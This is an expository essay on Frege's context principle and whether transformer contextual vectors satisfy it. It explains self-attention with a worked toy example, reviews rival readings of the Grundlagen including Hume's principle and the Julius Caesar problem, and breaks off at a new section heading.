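# Frege's context principle and whether contextual word vectors preserve meaning in context

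## What the context principle says and how a language model represents a word in a sentence

The German mathematician and philosopher Gottlob Frege laid down the context principle in *Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik* (*The Foundations of Arithmetic*, 1884). It is the rule that one should look for a word's meaning in a sentence and never in the word alone. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and machine translation, turn each word of a text into a list of numbers. In current models, the numbers for a given word change with the words around it. A few writers have concluded that these programs follow Frege's rule. Whether they are right depends on exactly what the rule requires and what happens to the numbers.

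### Frege's rule

Frege wrote the book to find out what numbers are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege* describes it as a non-technical outline of a larger project, the derivation of arithmetic from logic, which failed when Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in Frege's system in 1902. Little of the book is about word meaning, but at the end of the introduction Frege lists three principles that guided the whole inquiry: to separate the psychological sharply from the logical, and the subjective from the objective; to ask for the meaning of words in the context of a sentence, not in isolation ("im Satzzusammenhange, nicht in ihrer Vereinzelung"); and to keep the difference between concept and object in view.

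The rule about sentences supports the rule about psychology. Frege argues that someone who ignores the first is almost forced to take mental images or acts of the individual mind as the meanings of words. Someone who asks what "four" means outside any sentence will probably search for a mental image and find either none or the wrong one, such as the printed numeral. Frege remarks that even "only" may call up an image, but the image can differ from person to person and need not correspond to what the word contributes. Images of concrete things can also be wrong. People picture the earth as a ball of moderate size, know that it is nothing like that, and still make confident judgements about how big it is. So the image cannot be what the judgement is about, and a missing image is no reason to call a word meaningless.

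Frege restated the rule several times in the book, in different words. In §60 he writes that words really have a meaning only in a complete sentence, and that it is enough if the sentence as a whole has a sense, since its parts get their content from that. In §62 he writes that words mean something only in the context of a sentence. The introduction gives advice on how to inquire, but these passages make claims about whether words have meaning outside a sentence (§62) and where they get their content (§60). One can follow the advice and reject both claims, for instance by holding that a word has a meaning of its own that can be identified reliably only from the word's use. Scholars still dispute which of these Frege meant, and the answer depends largely on how one reads his treatment of number words.

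Frege's word "Satz" means sentence, although the standard English translation uses "proposition", which philosophers often use for what a sentence expresses. In §62, Frege writes of explaining the sense of a Satz that contains a number word, and something that contains words and has a sense is a sentence.

"Bedeutung" is the ordinary German word for meaning, and in 1884 Frege used it loosely. Within a few lines of §60, he says that words have Bedeutung, that the sentence has "Sinn" (sense) and that its parts have "Inhalt" (content), without distinguishing the three. *Über Sinn und Bedeutung* (*On Sense and Reference*, 1892) begins from the observation that statements of the form a = a and a = b differ in what we can learn from them. In an example from the earlier book, Columbus and the discoverer of America are the same man. "Columbus is Columbus" is uninformative, but "Columbus is the discoverer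 of America" states a historical fact. Frege explains that the two expressions have the same reference, the man they stand for, but different senses, the ways they present him. From then on he used "Bedeutung" as his technical term for reference. He also held that the sense of a whole sentence is the thought it expresses and its reference is its truth-value, true or false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege*, his views changed so much that he had to abandon an almost completed draft of his main work. The context principle predates the distinction between sense and reference, so a reader today has to decide whether it concerns one, the other, or something that covers both.

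The principle of compositionality, also often credited to Frege, says that the meanings of the parts of a complex expression and the way they are combined determine the meaning of the whole. For example, swapping "earth" and "moon" in "the earth has more mass than the moon", a sentence from §70 of the *Grundlagen*, turns a truth into a falsehood without changing which words are used. Compositionality accounts for this, and for the ease with which people understand sentences they have never met. But it seems to reverse the order in §60, which starts with the sentence and goes to its words. Frege himself used the example to take a sentence apart. If "the earth" is removed, what remains expresses the concept of having more mass than the moon. So far, it is an open question whether someone can hold both principles without arguing in a circle.

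### From one vector per word to one vector per occurrence

Language models start from text, and the hope that text alone could yield word meanings rests on the distributional hypothesis, which says that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. Its slogan comes from the linguist J. R. Firth: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Musil (2020), in *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, notes that company was only one of several levels of meaning for Firth. He prefers Zellig Harris's 1954 suggestion that differences in meaning go along with differences in distribution.

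The program word2vec, from 2013, turned this into a practical method. In its best-known version, a small neural network takes a word from a large body of text, predicts the words near it, and adjusts the numbers it stores for that word to reduce its errors. After many rounds, each word has a vector, an ordered list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Words with similar uses have arrows that point in similar directions. Arithmetic on the vectors also makes some sense. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". According to Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, word2vec won researchers over less because it predicted words well than because its vectors improved results on many other language tasks.

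These vectors are static, meaning that each word has the same vector in every sentence. Musil connects them to Frege's principle through the philosopher Ernst Tugendhat, who restated Frege's view in terms of "truth-value potential". Two expressions have the same potential if completing each into a sentence with the same words always gives two sentences that are both true or both false. Musil argues that Word2vec compares words across contexts in much the same way, though it cannot check truth and so relies on the corpus being mostly true. If it were trained on texts in which cats fly and belong to the whales, the vector for "cats" would be no good. On this reading, sentences affect a word's vector only during training. "Bank" therefore has a single vector for both rivers and money, which cannot indicate which of the two a given sentence is about.

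Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) designed the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*, and today's leading language models all descend from it. A transformer begins with one fixed vector, the input vector, for each word or piece of a word. It then computes a contextual vector for each occurrence, which carries information about the surrounding text. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) connect these two vectors to an old distinction in the philosophy of language between standing meaning and occasion meaning. A word's standing meaning is what it means by the conventions of the language, and its occasion meaning is what it contributes on a particular use. The input vector is a natural counterpart of the standing meaning, and the contextual vector is a natural counterpart of the occasion meaning.

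The parallel would fail if input vectors were mere placeholders and everything related to meaning were added later. Grindrod and Grindrod tested this on RoBERTa, a widely used open model with 50,265 vocabulary entries and 768 numbers in each vector. They used a standard algorithm to sort the input vectors into 200 clusters, then inspected the clusters by eye. They set aside 74 that held symbols, fragments or a handful of forms of one word. Of the remaining 126, 67 clearly grouped words by meaning, such as body parts, clothing, family relations, musical terms and words of praise. Because judgments by eye can be too generous, they also compared the clusters with people's ratings of words on scales such as pleasantness and concreteness, again with positive results. A word therefore enters a transformer with something like a dictionary entry already attached. This makes it harder to apply §62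 of the *Grundlagen* to the model, although the model did learn the entry from sentences.

### Self-attention, step by step

Self-attention turns input vectors into contextual ones. For each word, the model applies three linear maps, whose weights are set in training, to the current vector. This produces three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. *Machine Learning* (2025) describes the keys as detectors that respond to certain types of query and route attention to the relevant value.

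To update a given word, the model takes that word's query and forms its dot product with the key of every word in the text, the word itself included. (A dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.) This gives one score per word. The model divides the scores by the square root of the keys' dimension, which keeps them from growing so large that training stalls. It then applies the softmax function: raise the number e to the power of each score, and divide each result by the total. Out come positive weights that sum to 1. Finally the model multiplies each word's value by its weight and adds everything up, and the sum replaces the old vector. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues, where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all the words and d is the dimension of the keys:

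Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

All words go through this procedure at the same time. The next layer then repeats it on the new vectors, using its own weights.

In a toy version with two dimensions, "bank" is (1, 1), "river" is (0, 2) and "money" is (2, 0). The first number loosely relates to finance and the second to water. This version omits the division and the three maps, so each word's vector serves as its query, key and value. When "bank" is next to "river", its dot product with itself is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, and its dot product with "river" is 1 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. Equal scores yield equal weights, so the new vector for "bank" is half of (1, 1) plus half of (0, 2), which is (0.5, 1.5). Next to "money", the scores are again 2 and 2, and the new vector is (1.5, 0.5).

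Cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, is the usual measure of how far two such vectors have moved apart. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular vectors. Before self-attention, the two occurrences of "bank" have the same vector, so their similarity is 1. Afterwards, the dot product is 0.5 × 1.5 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.5, each length is the square root of 2.5, and the similarity is 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6. A second round lowers the similarity to about 0.31. The first round has also moved "river" slightly towards "bank", to about (0.12, 1.88), and in the second round "bank" gives "river" a weight of 0.59. The vector for "bank" becomes roughly (0.27, 1.73) beside "river" and (1.73, 0.27) beside "money".

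The toy leaves out several parts of a trained model, most importantly the learned maps. In the toy, a word gives weight to words that resemble it, but in a trained model the query and the key come from different maps, so a pronoun can give most of its weight to a noun it does not resemble. A real layer also runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel and combines their results. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 96 in each of its 96 layers. Around the attention step, the model also adds the old vector back to the new one, rescales the result, and passes each word's vector separately through a small feed-forward network. With these additions, the contextual vector for "bank" need not be a blend of the input vectors of "bank" and its neighbours, as it must be in the toy.

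The toy example also leaves out word order. Without position information, self-attention would give "earth" the same vector in "the earth has more mass than the moon" and "the moon has more mass than the earth", so the vectors would lose the difference in meaning that compositionality explains. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a pattern of numbers for each position to the input vectors, and later models mark order in their own ways.

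Masking bears more directly on Frege's principle because it can keep a word's vector from reflecting the whole sentence. In the original transformer's encoder, which processed the sentence to be translated, every word could draw on every other. In the decoder, which produced the translation, each word could draw only on itself and the words before it, because the model set the weights of later words to zero. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is based on the encoder, and the GPT models are based on the decoder. In a GPT-type model, "bank" gets exactly the same vector in "The bank of the river flooded" and "The bank of England raised rates", because the words that distinguish the two come later. The vectors for those later words can reflect which sense of "bank" is meant, but the vector at "bank" doesn't change. A contextual vector can also reflect more than the sentence, which was Frege's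 unit, because the text a model processes at once usually runs over many sentences and self-attention doesn't treat sentence boundaries specially.

### The claim that attention is Frege's principle

Ghojogh and Babaie (2023), in *On Philomatics and Psychomatics for Combining Philosophy and Psychology with Mathematics*, write that the attention mechanism is "basically using" Frege's context principle. Their example is "bank", which gets different vectors in a sentence about money and a sentence about plants on a river. They say attention also embodies Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that meaning is use and W. V. Quine's view that the unit of meaning is the whole of science. According to them, all three views define a word's meaning by the context it appears in. But Frege's context is a sentence, while Quine's is everything we believe, so a mechanism that satisfies both equally well probably satisfies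 a weaker principle than either.

They say that words attend to each other more the more similar they are, which describes the toy model better than an actual language model. Like Musil, they also credit part of the principle to Frege's work of 1892, although the wording they have in mind already appears in §62 of the *Grundlagen*. The date matters because by 1892 Frege used "Bedeutung" to mean reference.

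A master's thesis from Zagreb, Đudajek's *Fregeovo načelo kontekstualnosti u kontekstu suvremenih jezičnih tehnologija* (Frege's context principle in the context of modern language technologies, 2021), reached a similar conclusion earlier. It argues that BERT moved the bearer of meaning from the word to the sentence, as Frege had insisted. The evidence is mostly from translation. Google's translator used to render "caught red handed" into Croatian as something about red hands, and now gives the Croatian for "caught in the act". Đudajek grants that BERT's makers never mention Frege, but takes this as support for him, because engineers with no interest in philosophy arrived at the same view of context on their own.

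Recurrent networks, which the transformer replaced, also produced vectors that depended on context, because they processed a text one word at a time and carried forward a record of the earlier words. Đudajek is therefore wrong to say that the older systems treated words in isolation, and this weakens the point. Grindrod identifies their real weaknesses as trouble with long distances and the slowness of working in sequence. Vaswani and colleagues defend self-attention on the same grounds, saying that it needs less computation per layer, allows more work in parallel, and shortens the paths between distant words. If sensitivity to context were enough for Frege's principle, recurrent networks would have satisfied it already.

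Musil thinks static vectors, which stay the same in every sentence, follow Frege's context principle, while Ghojogh and Babaie think contextual vectors follow it because they change. Both could be right only if "following the context principle" has two meanings. It could mean that a word gets its meaning from sentences, or that its meaning varies from one sentence to the next. §60 of the *Grundlagen* supports the first reading. In the passages where he states the principle, Frege never says that a word's meaning varies. He held that the number four is the same for everyone who deals with it, and he wanted the principle in order to secure that kind of objectivity.

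There is also some doubt about whether Frege's principle can be compared with what language models do. *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* distinguishes context in a broad sense, which includes behaviour and imagination, from the distribution of words across texts, and associates language models with the second. A vector is also a list of numbers, which may or may not count as a meaning. Grindrod assumes that models interpret sentences and that they do so in the contextual vectors, though he admits that this is controversial. He suggests that sceptics can instead treat the model as scientists treat other models, as a stand-in that shows how interpretation could work. Even on that view, the comparison is worthwhile, because one can ask whether the vectors behave as meanings do under Frege's principle.

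Nearly every theory of language accepts that context matters, so a fair test has to be more specific. It should take one kind of expression at a time and establish how the sentence affects the word's vector and whether it creates the word's meaning, selects it from several, adjusts it, or merely reveals it. It should then check whether the vector changes when, and only when, the meaning does. The fall from 1 to 0.6 shows only that the vector changed, and it would have been the same if "bank" had only one meaning.

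## Number words, the case Frege made the principle for

Frege needed the context principle because of number words like "four". Before he applies it in §60 of the *Grundlagen*, he spends half the book on other people's accounts of number. Most of them fail by treating a number either as a physical feature of things or as an idea in somebody's head. He blames both failures on the habit of taking the word by itself and looking for something to match it.

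### Heaps of pebbles and private ideas

John Stuart Mill gave the physical account. He held that all knowledge, including arithmetic, comes from observation, so the definition of 3 has to state the fact that some collections make a triangular impression on the senses and can be separated into a pair and a single thing. Frege replies that, on this view, 2 + 1 would not be 3 if everything in the world were nailed down. He adds that three strokes of a clock never make a triangular impression on anyone, and neither do the tastes sweet, sour and bitter. The blind people of the German Empire have a number although nobody has gathered them in one place, and a thousand grains of wheat are still a thousand after the farmer has sown them.

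A more serious problem for Mill is that a physical thing has no number of its own. One pair of boots can be the same visible and tangible thing as two boots, even though the numbers differ. Frege concludes that a statement of number is about a concept, meaning something that things can fall under, such as *boot* or *moon of Jupiter*. The number therefore changes with the concept, from one for *pair of boots* to two for *boot*, while the physical thing stays the same.

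Psychologism is the view that logic and mathematics rest on facts about how people think. Frege's example is Stricker, who traced ideas of number to muscular sensations and admitted that the word "hundred" brought only the sign 100 to his mind. Frege replies that someone else may picture the letter C, so neither picture can be the number. If two were an idea, each person would have their own, and there would be many millions of twos, with more appearing as children grew up. On this view, a number as large as ten to the tenth power might not exist, because nobody had ever formed an idea of it.

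He also asks readers to picture a green meadow, then replace "a" with "one" in the description. "Green" corresponds to something in the picture, but "one" adds nothing. Readers who picture the printed word "Gold" can say that it has four letters without changing the picture. Nobody can picture zero visible stars, only a clouded sky, which contains nothing that corresponds to "star" or "zero".

Fulugonio (2008), in *El principio fregeano del contexto en Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik*, reads Frege's discussion of number as an argument by elimination. Numbers could be products of the mind, properties of things or collections, or objects in their own right. Frege rejects all but the last, then uses the context principle to answer the objection that we cannot picture such objects. On this interpretation, the principle serves mainly to refute rival views. Fulugonio points out that Frege says the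 parts of a sentence get their content from the sense of the whole, but doesn't explain how.

The objection about private ideas also applies to vectors. Two language models trained separately end up with different vectors for "two", so if the vector were the meaning, there would be as many twos as models. Even within one model, the values in a vector are arbitrary, because an engineer could reorder the entries of every vector in the same way, rearrange the weights to match, and get the same text out.

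A thought experiment in §26 suggests how Frege might have dealt with this. In projective geometry, swapping points and planes in any theorem gives another theorem. Frege imagines two beings, one of whom perceives a point wherever the other perceives a plane. They would agree on every theorem and never discover the difference. The word "point" would have an objective meaning for both of them, provided that meaning didn't include how either of them perceives points. By the same reasoning, whatever a vector captures of "two" must lie in its relations to other vectors, such as cosine similarities, and in how the model uses it. Shuffling changes neither. Vectors therefore handle this problem better than mental pictures do, though a pattern of relations still falls short of being a number.

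### Four wordings of one rule

Cariani (2017), in *A Context Principle for the 21st Century*, counts four statements of the principle in the book: the advice in the introduction, the claims about having meaning in §60 and §62, and a rule in §106, where Frege looks back over his argument. The rule is to *explain* a word's meaning in the context of a sentence and not in isolation. Frege adds that following this rule is the only way to avoid the physical view of number without falling into the psychological one.

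English readers have a further reason for care, because most know the book through J. L. Austin's translation. Kremer (2008), in *The Foundations of Arithmetic*, a review of a later version, describes Austin's translation as well loved but less than literal, and at times mixed with interpretation. In Austin's §62, the problem is to "define" the sense of a sentence containing a number word, but Frege's verb, "erklären", can mean "explain" as well as "define". So even in §62, where he states most starkly that words mean something only in a sentence, Frege immediately concludes that what matters is to explain the sense of a sentence.

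At the end of §60, however, Frege writes that in calling numbers self-subsistent he does not mean that a number word designates anything outside a sentence. He means only to rule out its use as a predicate or attribute, a use that alters its meaning somewhat. He thus concedes that a number word's meaning can vary slightly with the sentence. "Four" in "Jupiter has four moons" differs slightly in meaning from "four" in "the number of Jupiter's moons is four". But Frege treats the difference as a nuisance that a paraphrase can always remove, and wherever "four" names a number, he takes it to name the same one.

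That gives a fairly exact specification for a contextual vector. The vector for "four" should differ between the adjective and the name, but it should be the same in "the number of Jupiter's moons is four" and "the number of letters in 'Gold' is four". A transformer's vector will differ between those two sentences as well, because self-attention mixes in information about Jupiter in one and about a word in the other. If part of the vector stays the same, someone has to find it and separate it from the rest.

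Frege thought the principle would help outside arithmetic too, and his example is the infinitesimal. Mathematicians wrote equations such as df(x) = g(x)dx, in which dx was supposed to be a nonzero length smaller than any ordinary length. Someone who asks what "dx" means by itself will look for a line segment with two distinct ends and that length, and will not find one. In a footnote Frege writes that the point is to define the sense of the equation, not to produce the segment. For the function x², we can explain the equation d(x²) = 2x dx, and see that it is true, without saying what dx is. The equation means that the ratio ((x + h)² − x²)/h, which equals 2x + h, comes as close as you like to 2x as h shrinks towards zero.

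The parallel with number words is imperfect, which matters later. Once the equation has been explained in this way, "dx" stands for nothing, because it is only a piece of notation that the explanation eliminates. Frege wants "four" to be the name of an object even after it has been explained in the same way.

### Plates, knives and the number of moons

In §62, Frege asks how a number can be given to us if we have no picture of it. His answer is to explain the sense of sentences in which number words occur. If numbers are objects, some of these sentences must let us recognise a number as the same one again. Frege has already rewritten "Jupiter has four moons" (the number known in 1884) as "the number of Jupiter's moons is four", where "is" means "is the same as". He therefore has to explain "the number of Fs is the same as the number of Gs" without using the phrase "the number of".

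A waiter shows how to do it. To make sure there are as many knives as plates on a table, the waiter does not have to count either. It is enough to put one knife immediately to the right of each plate and leave no knife anywhere else. The relation *lies immediately to the right of* then pairs off knives and plates with none left over. In general:

the number of Fs = the number of Gs, if and only if some relation pairs each F with exactly one G and each G with exactly one F.

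Logic can express "exactly one" without a number word, by requiring that if the relation pairs a thing with y and also with z, then y and z are the same thing. The moons of Jupiter and the letters of "Gold" can be paired this way: Io with G, Europa with o, Ganymede with l and Callisto with d. Philosophers now call the statement Hume's principle because Frege quotes David Hume for the idea.

Frege defends this unusual kind of definition with an example from geometry. He rephrases "line a is parallel to line b" as "the direction of a is the same as the direction of b". The new sentence divides the same content differently, which yields a new concept, *direction*. Teachers often define parallel lines as lines with the same direction. Frege thinks this reverses the proper order, because people can picture parallel lines but cannot picture a direction separately from the line that has it.

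This is the context principle in its positive role. Frege started from the sense of a whole sentence and derived a term for a number from it, without having to point at a number or imagine one.

### Julius Caesar

Frege then objects that the rule settles whether the direction of a is the direction of b, but not whether the direction of the Earth's axis is England. He admits that nobody will confuse the two, but the definition isn't what prevents the confusion, since it covers only identities with "the direction of" on both sides. In §56 he had made the same complaint about an earlier attempt to define the numbers one by one. That attempt gave a sense to phrases like "the number 1 belongs to the concept F", but it gave no way to decide whether a concept has the number Julius Caesar, or whether Caesar is a number at all. Philosophers call this the Julius Caesar problem.

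He tries two repairs. The first adds that a thing is a direction if it is the direction of some line. But to apply this to England, we would already have to know whether England is the direction of some line, which is the original question. The second counts as directions only the things that the definition itself has introduced. But the way someone introduces an object is not a property of the object. If every object could be given in only one way, all true identities would be as empty as "Columbus is Columbus", whereas equations are useful precisely because they let us recognise the same thing when it is given in a different way.

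So in §68 he explicitly defines the number of Fs as the extension of the concept *equinumerous with F*. Two concepts are equinumerous if the pairing test succeeds for them, and an extension is, roughly, the collection of everything that falls under a concept. The number of Jupiter's moons is therefore a collection to which *moon of Jupiter* and *letter in "Gold"* both belong. He can then begin the number series by defining 0 as the number of the concept *not identical with itself*, under which nothing falls, and 1 as the number of the concept *identical with 0*.

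The move puzzles people because a principle about sentences seems to have led Frege to define a term on its own. Michael Dummett, an influential interpreter of Frege, held that Frege simply abandons the contextual definition at this point. Fulugonio disagrees, arguing that the explicit definition uses equinumerosity, which is the content of the contextual one, so Frege could not have stated or justified it without first explaining the sentence. The text seems to support Fulugonio, because Frege immediately checks, in §69, that the new definition makes identities between numbers true in exactly the cases where the pairing test does.

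But the definition may only move the problem. Whether Caesar is a number now depends on whether he is an extension, and Frege writes that he is assuming people know what the extension of a concept is. In §107 he even says that he attaches no decisive importance to using extensions. Like Frege, Schirn (2002), in *Second-Order Abstraction, Logicism and Julius Caesar*, holds that Hume's principle fails because it leaves open what number terms refer to.

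We can compute the cosine similarity of "Caesar" and "four" as we would for any two words, but the result can't supply the criterion of identity that Frege lacked. A low similarity would reflect that people write differently about generals and numbers, but they also write differently about Columbus and the discoverer of America, who are the same man. Identity, unlike similarity, does not come in degrees, so no threshold on the cosine would provide the criterion. Frege's remark about England would also apply to a low score, since we and everyone who wrote the training text already knew that Caesar was not a number.

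### What each reading would ask of a vector

Read literally, §62 means that a word has no meaning outside a sentence. Janssen, in *Frege, contextuality and compositionality*, argues that Frege meant this. Throughout the book, Frege attacks people who assign meanings to words in isolation, dismisses the search for what "dx" stands for, and never treats the meaning of a word as the basis for a sentence's meaning. Janssen goes further and holds that in Frege's actual proposal only the sentence has meaning, and even the words inside it have none.

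That last step is hard to reconcile with the text. In §57 Frege writes that "the number of Jupiter's moons" designates the same object as "four", and in §62 he anticipates assigning a word to a number as its proper name. Words that designate objects and serve as names have some meaning, at least within their sentences. Infinitesimals do fit Janssen's account, but in their case, as we saw, the symbol vanishes.

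Cariani rejects the literal reading, on which a word means nothing by itself, but has some sympathy for what might lie behind it. Word meaning might be like the direction of an arrow on a page, which isn't settled until someone says whether they mean north or the margin, or like the role of a G sharp, which is not the dominant of anything when heard alone. But the name "Michelle Obama" has a meaning by itself on any theory of names. The literal claim also doesn't help against psychologism, because someone could agree that "four" means nothing by itself and still insist that within a sentence it means a mental picture.

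A transformer would satisfy the literal reading if nothing to do with meaning were attached to a word before the rest of the sentence affected it. RoBERTa fails this test, since Grindrod and Grindrod found many of its input vectors grouped by meaning. Giving each word a random code and never adjusting it in training wouldn't help much. The first layer applies learned weights to the code, and until attention brings in the neighbouring words, the result for any one word is the same in every sentence, apart from the effect of its position. The model would still have a fixed entry for each word, only one step later. Some fixed contribution seems unavoidable, because a word that brought nothing of its own to the sentence could make no difference to it. No word vector, static or contextual, could satisfy Janssen's stronger version, since both kinds assign something to a part of the sentence.

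The opposite extreme is the idea that a word's meaning is only its contribution to the meanings of sentences, much as a striker's tactical task is whatever the striker contributes to the team's task. Cariani thinks this is part of what Frege had in mind but too weak to be all of it. Practically every modern theory of meaning respects it, and it doesn't explain why someone who ignored the principle would be driven to take mental pictures as the meanings of words, which is the one consequence Frege insists on.

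Vectors meet the weak version almost automatically if "contribution" means contribution to the model's output, since affecting the output is all a vector does. Frege's own notion is more demanding, because he meant contribution to truth. Replacing "four" with "five" in "the number of letters in 'Gold' is four" makes a true sentence false, while replacing it with "the number of moons that Galileo discovered" keeps the sentence true. So if vectors captured contribution to truth, the vector for "four" would be far from the one for "five" and close to the one for the phrase about Galileo. A method based on shared surroundings should tend to put "four" closer to "five" instead, because the two can follow or precede nearly all the same words. This is a difficulty for Musil's comparison between word2vec and Tugendhat's truth-value potential, and contextual vectors do not obviously escape it.

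Dummett's reading gives the sentence priority without denying that words have meanings. In the version Cariani quotes, we can grasp the parts of a thought only as potential parts of complete thoughts. Janssen reports an earlier version, in which talking about a word's meaning makes sense only as preparation for considering a sentence's meaning. In either version, "four" may have a meaning we can state by itself, but nobody could understand the word without some idea of how to use it to say that there are four of something.

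Something like this is true of input vectors. The vector for "four" is used only to process text, and a model learns it only from text. But the sentence has no special role. A model learns from headings, lists and half-finished lines just as it does from sentences, and its task at each step is to predict a word, not to express a complete thought. Dummett's priority is also a claim about understanding, so it would hold of a model only if the model understood something, and the order of training can't settle whether it does.

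Cariani calls another family of readings metasemantic. Metasemantics is the study of why expressions have the meanings they have. It is a matter of semantics that a red octagonal sign means that cars must stop, and a matter of metasemantics that it means this because the traffic authority laid it down. On the metasemantic reading, a word means what it does partly because a range of sentences containing it are meaningful. Robert Stainton examined this reading critically, according to Cariani. Øystein Linnebo defends it, and in *Frege's context principle and reference to natural numbers* (2008) he develops it into an account of how anyone can refer to numbers. The reading removes the apparent conflict with compositionality, since the sentence can be the source of a word's meaning even if the word's meaning then helps to determine the sentence's. It also fits the end of §60 better than any rival,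 because Frege writes there that the parts get their content *through* the sense of the whole.

*Linnebo on reference by abstraction* grants that Linnebo can answer Dummett's challenge to the idea that terms like "the direction of a" refer. But it argues that Linnebo's explanation of how they refer brings back the Caesar problem, because it leaves a kind of indeterminacy about what they refer to.

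Of all the readings, the metasemantic one comes closest to describing language models, and it has nothing to do with vectors changing from sentence to sentence. The vector for "four" has the values it has because of the sentences in the training text. This is equally true of word2vec vectors and of a transformer's input and contextual vectors. But the metasemantic principle appeals to sentences being *meaningful*, while training needs only strings of words, so a large body of grammatical nonsense would produce vectors too. You also couldn't tell from the finished vectors alone whether the principle held of them, because it concerns how they got their content. Cariani makes the general point that you cannot tell from a semantic model whether it respects the context principle.

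Cariani objects to the metasemantic reading mainly because it makes Frege assert too much. In §§58–60 Frege needs only to show that it is *possible* to refer to something nobody can picture. A general theory of where all word meaning comes from would be far more than he needs for that, especially since he gives no argument for it.

Cariani invents a word to separate the two questions. Suppose someone with the authority gathers the people of the Earth and decrees that "wowee" shall name the largest star in the universe, and everyone goes along with it. If there is a single largest star, "wowee" refers to it because of the decree, and that completes the metasemantic explanation. To know that the decree worked, though, someone must know that no two stars tie for largest. Alexis, a character in the example, knows this and can vouch for the word. She may have derived it from physics, measured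 every star, or heard it from a very knowledgeable being, but how she learned it doesn't help explain why "wowee" refers to the star.

On Cariani's licensing reading, the context principle is about what Alexis provides. We may accept a definition of a name only if we have a guarantee that it names exactly one thing. Frege's imagined opponent thinks that only perception could give this guarantee, so no definition of "four" could be acceptable, because no one can perceive numbers. The principle points to another way of getting the guarantee, by making sure that every identity statement containing the name is meaningful.

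The *Grundlagen* supports the licensing reading more than Cariani's paper brings out. In a footnote, Frege rejects "the greatest proper fraction" as senseless, because before using such a phrase to pick out an object one must show that something falls under the concept and that only one thing does. (For any fraction below 1 there is a greater one, still below 1.) The reading also explains why the Caesar problem was so serious. In §107 Frege writes that a recognition sentence must *always* have a sense, and "the number of Jupiter's moons is Julius Caesar" did not have one. By the standard Cariani describes, Hume's principle was not licensed, and Frege was right to look for something else. The reading is weakest at §60, since a remark about how words get their content is an odd way to talk about our right to rely on a definition.

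Understood this way, the principle offers a way to justify a definition, and Cariani concludes that there is no such thing as obeying it. A vector can therefore neither satisfy nor violate it. A transformer produces vectors for "wowee" and "the greatest proper fraction" just as it does for "four", so having a vector doesn't guarantee that an expression stands for an object. A model might well write out a proof that exactly one thing fits a description, but the guarantee would then come from the proof, which would work equally well on paper.

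Cariani's reading also narrows the principle's scope. Dummett wanted it to cover names of every kind, but on Cariani's reading, sentences are only one of several ways to guarantee that a word stands for something. Someone who has met Michelle Obama can be sure that her name stands for someone without a theory of identity statements. If Cariani is right, the principle is needed mainly for words for abstract objects, which we cannot meet, and "bank", the standard example in discussions of contextual vectors, is not one of those words.

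### Whether Frege gave it up

Frege never stated the principle again after 1884. Michael Resnik concluded in 1967 that he had dropped it, while Dummett argued for decades that a version survives. Cariani thinks Frege most plausibly stopped relying on the principle openly but may have kept relying on the thought behind it. Janssen sees a change by 1892, because in *On Sense and Reference* Frege accepts that at least some expressions within a sentence have a meaning of their own. But it is doubtful that Frege had denied this in the *Grundlagen*, and unless he had, accepting it was not a change.

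The best evidence on Dummett's side comes from the *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (*Basic Laws of Arithmetic*, 1893), where Frege carried out his derivation of arithmetic in symbols. In §§29–31 he tries to prove that every expression of his symbolic language refers to exactly one thing. Linnebo (2004), in *Frege's Proof of Referentiality*, finds in those sections a more sophisticated form of the context principle. Leaving out some complications, Frege's tests are these:

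A name refers if combining it with any predicate that refers always yields an expression that refers.

A predicate refers if combining it with any name that refers always yields an expression that refers.

The word "sentence" is missing because Frege had come to regard sentences as names too, either of the True or of the False. This somewhat supports Resnik, since the context that matters is no longer specifically a sentence.

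The tests are circular, because the test for names relies on predicates and the test for predicates relies on names. Linnebo shows that this circularity already threatened the principle of 1884. A name has to work in more than a few chosen sentences, but we can't require it to work in every sentence, because some fail through a fault in another word. So we have to require that it work with every predicate that is itself in order, and then explain what it means for a predicate to be in order. Frege knew about this difficulty. He denied that the tests were definitions and used them to enlarge a stock of approved expressions step by step. He began with names of the True and the False, then admitted a new expression if combining it with those already in the stock always produced something that refers.

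Training a language model involves the same mutual dependence, since what the model learns about "four" and what it learns about "moons" depend on each other. The model has no approved stock to start from, so all the vectors begin as random numbers and change together until the predictions improve. This coordinates the vectors with one another, but leaves open whether a system that learns only from sentences could ever connect them with anything else.

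Frege's proof cannot be right, because it would have shown his system to be free of contradiction, and Russell found a contradiction in it. Linnebo argues that the step-by-step method is nonetheless sound, but that Frege applied it where it doesn't work. It works for directions because two lines have the same direction exactly when they are parallel, and one can settle whether they are parallel without mentioning directions. Hume's principle is different, because the things it pairs off may themselves be numbers. Frege needed such cases to prove that the number series never ends, since his proof counts the numbers up to any given one. For example, 0, 1, 2 and 3 make four numbers, so after 3 there is another. To pair these numbers off, one must already be able to tell them apart, but the method was supposed to supply the identities between numbers.

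## A small language in which word meanings are derived from sentences

Frege's tests made names and predicates depend on each other. The context principle and compositionality seem to create a similar circle, in which the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words, which in turn depend on the meaning of the sentence. The logician Wilfrid Hodges avoided the circle by assuming only that whole sentences have meanings. He used these to derive a meaning for every word, and the word meanings then determine the meanings of the sentences. A language with three names and two verbs is enough to show how this works.

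### Two principles called Frege's

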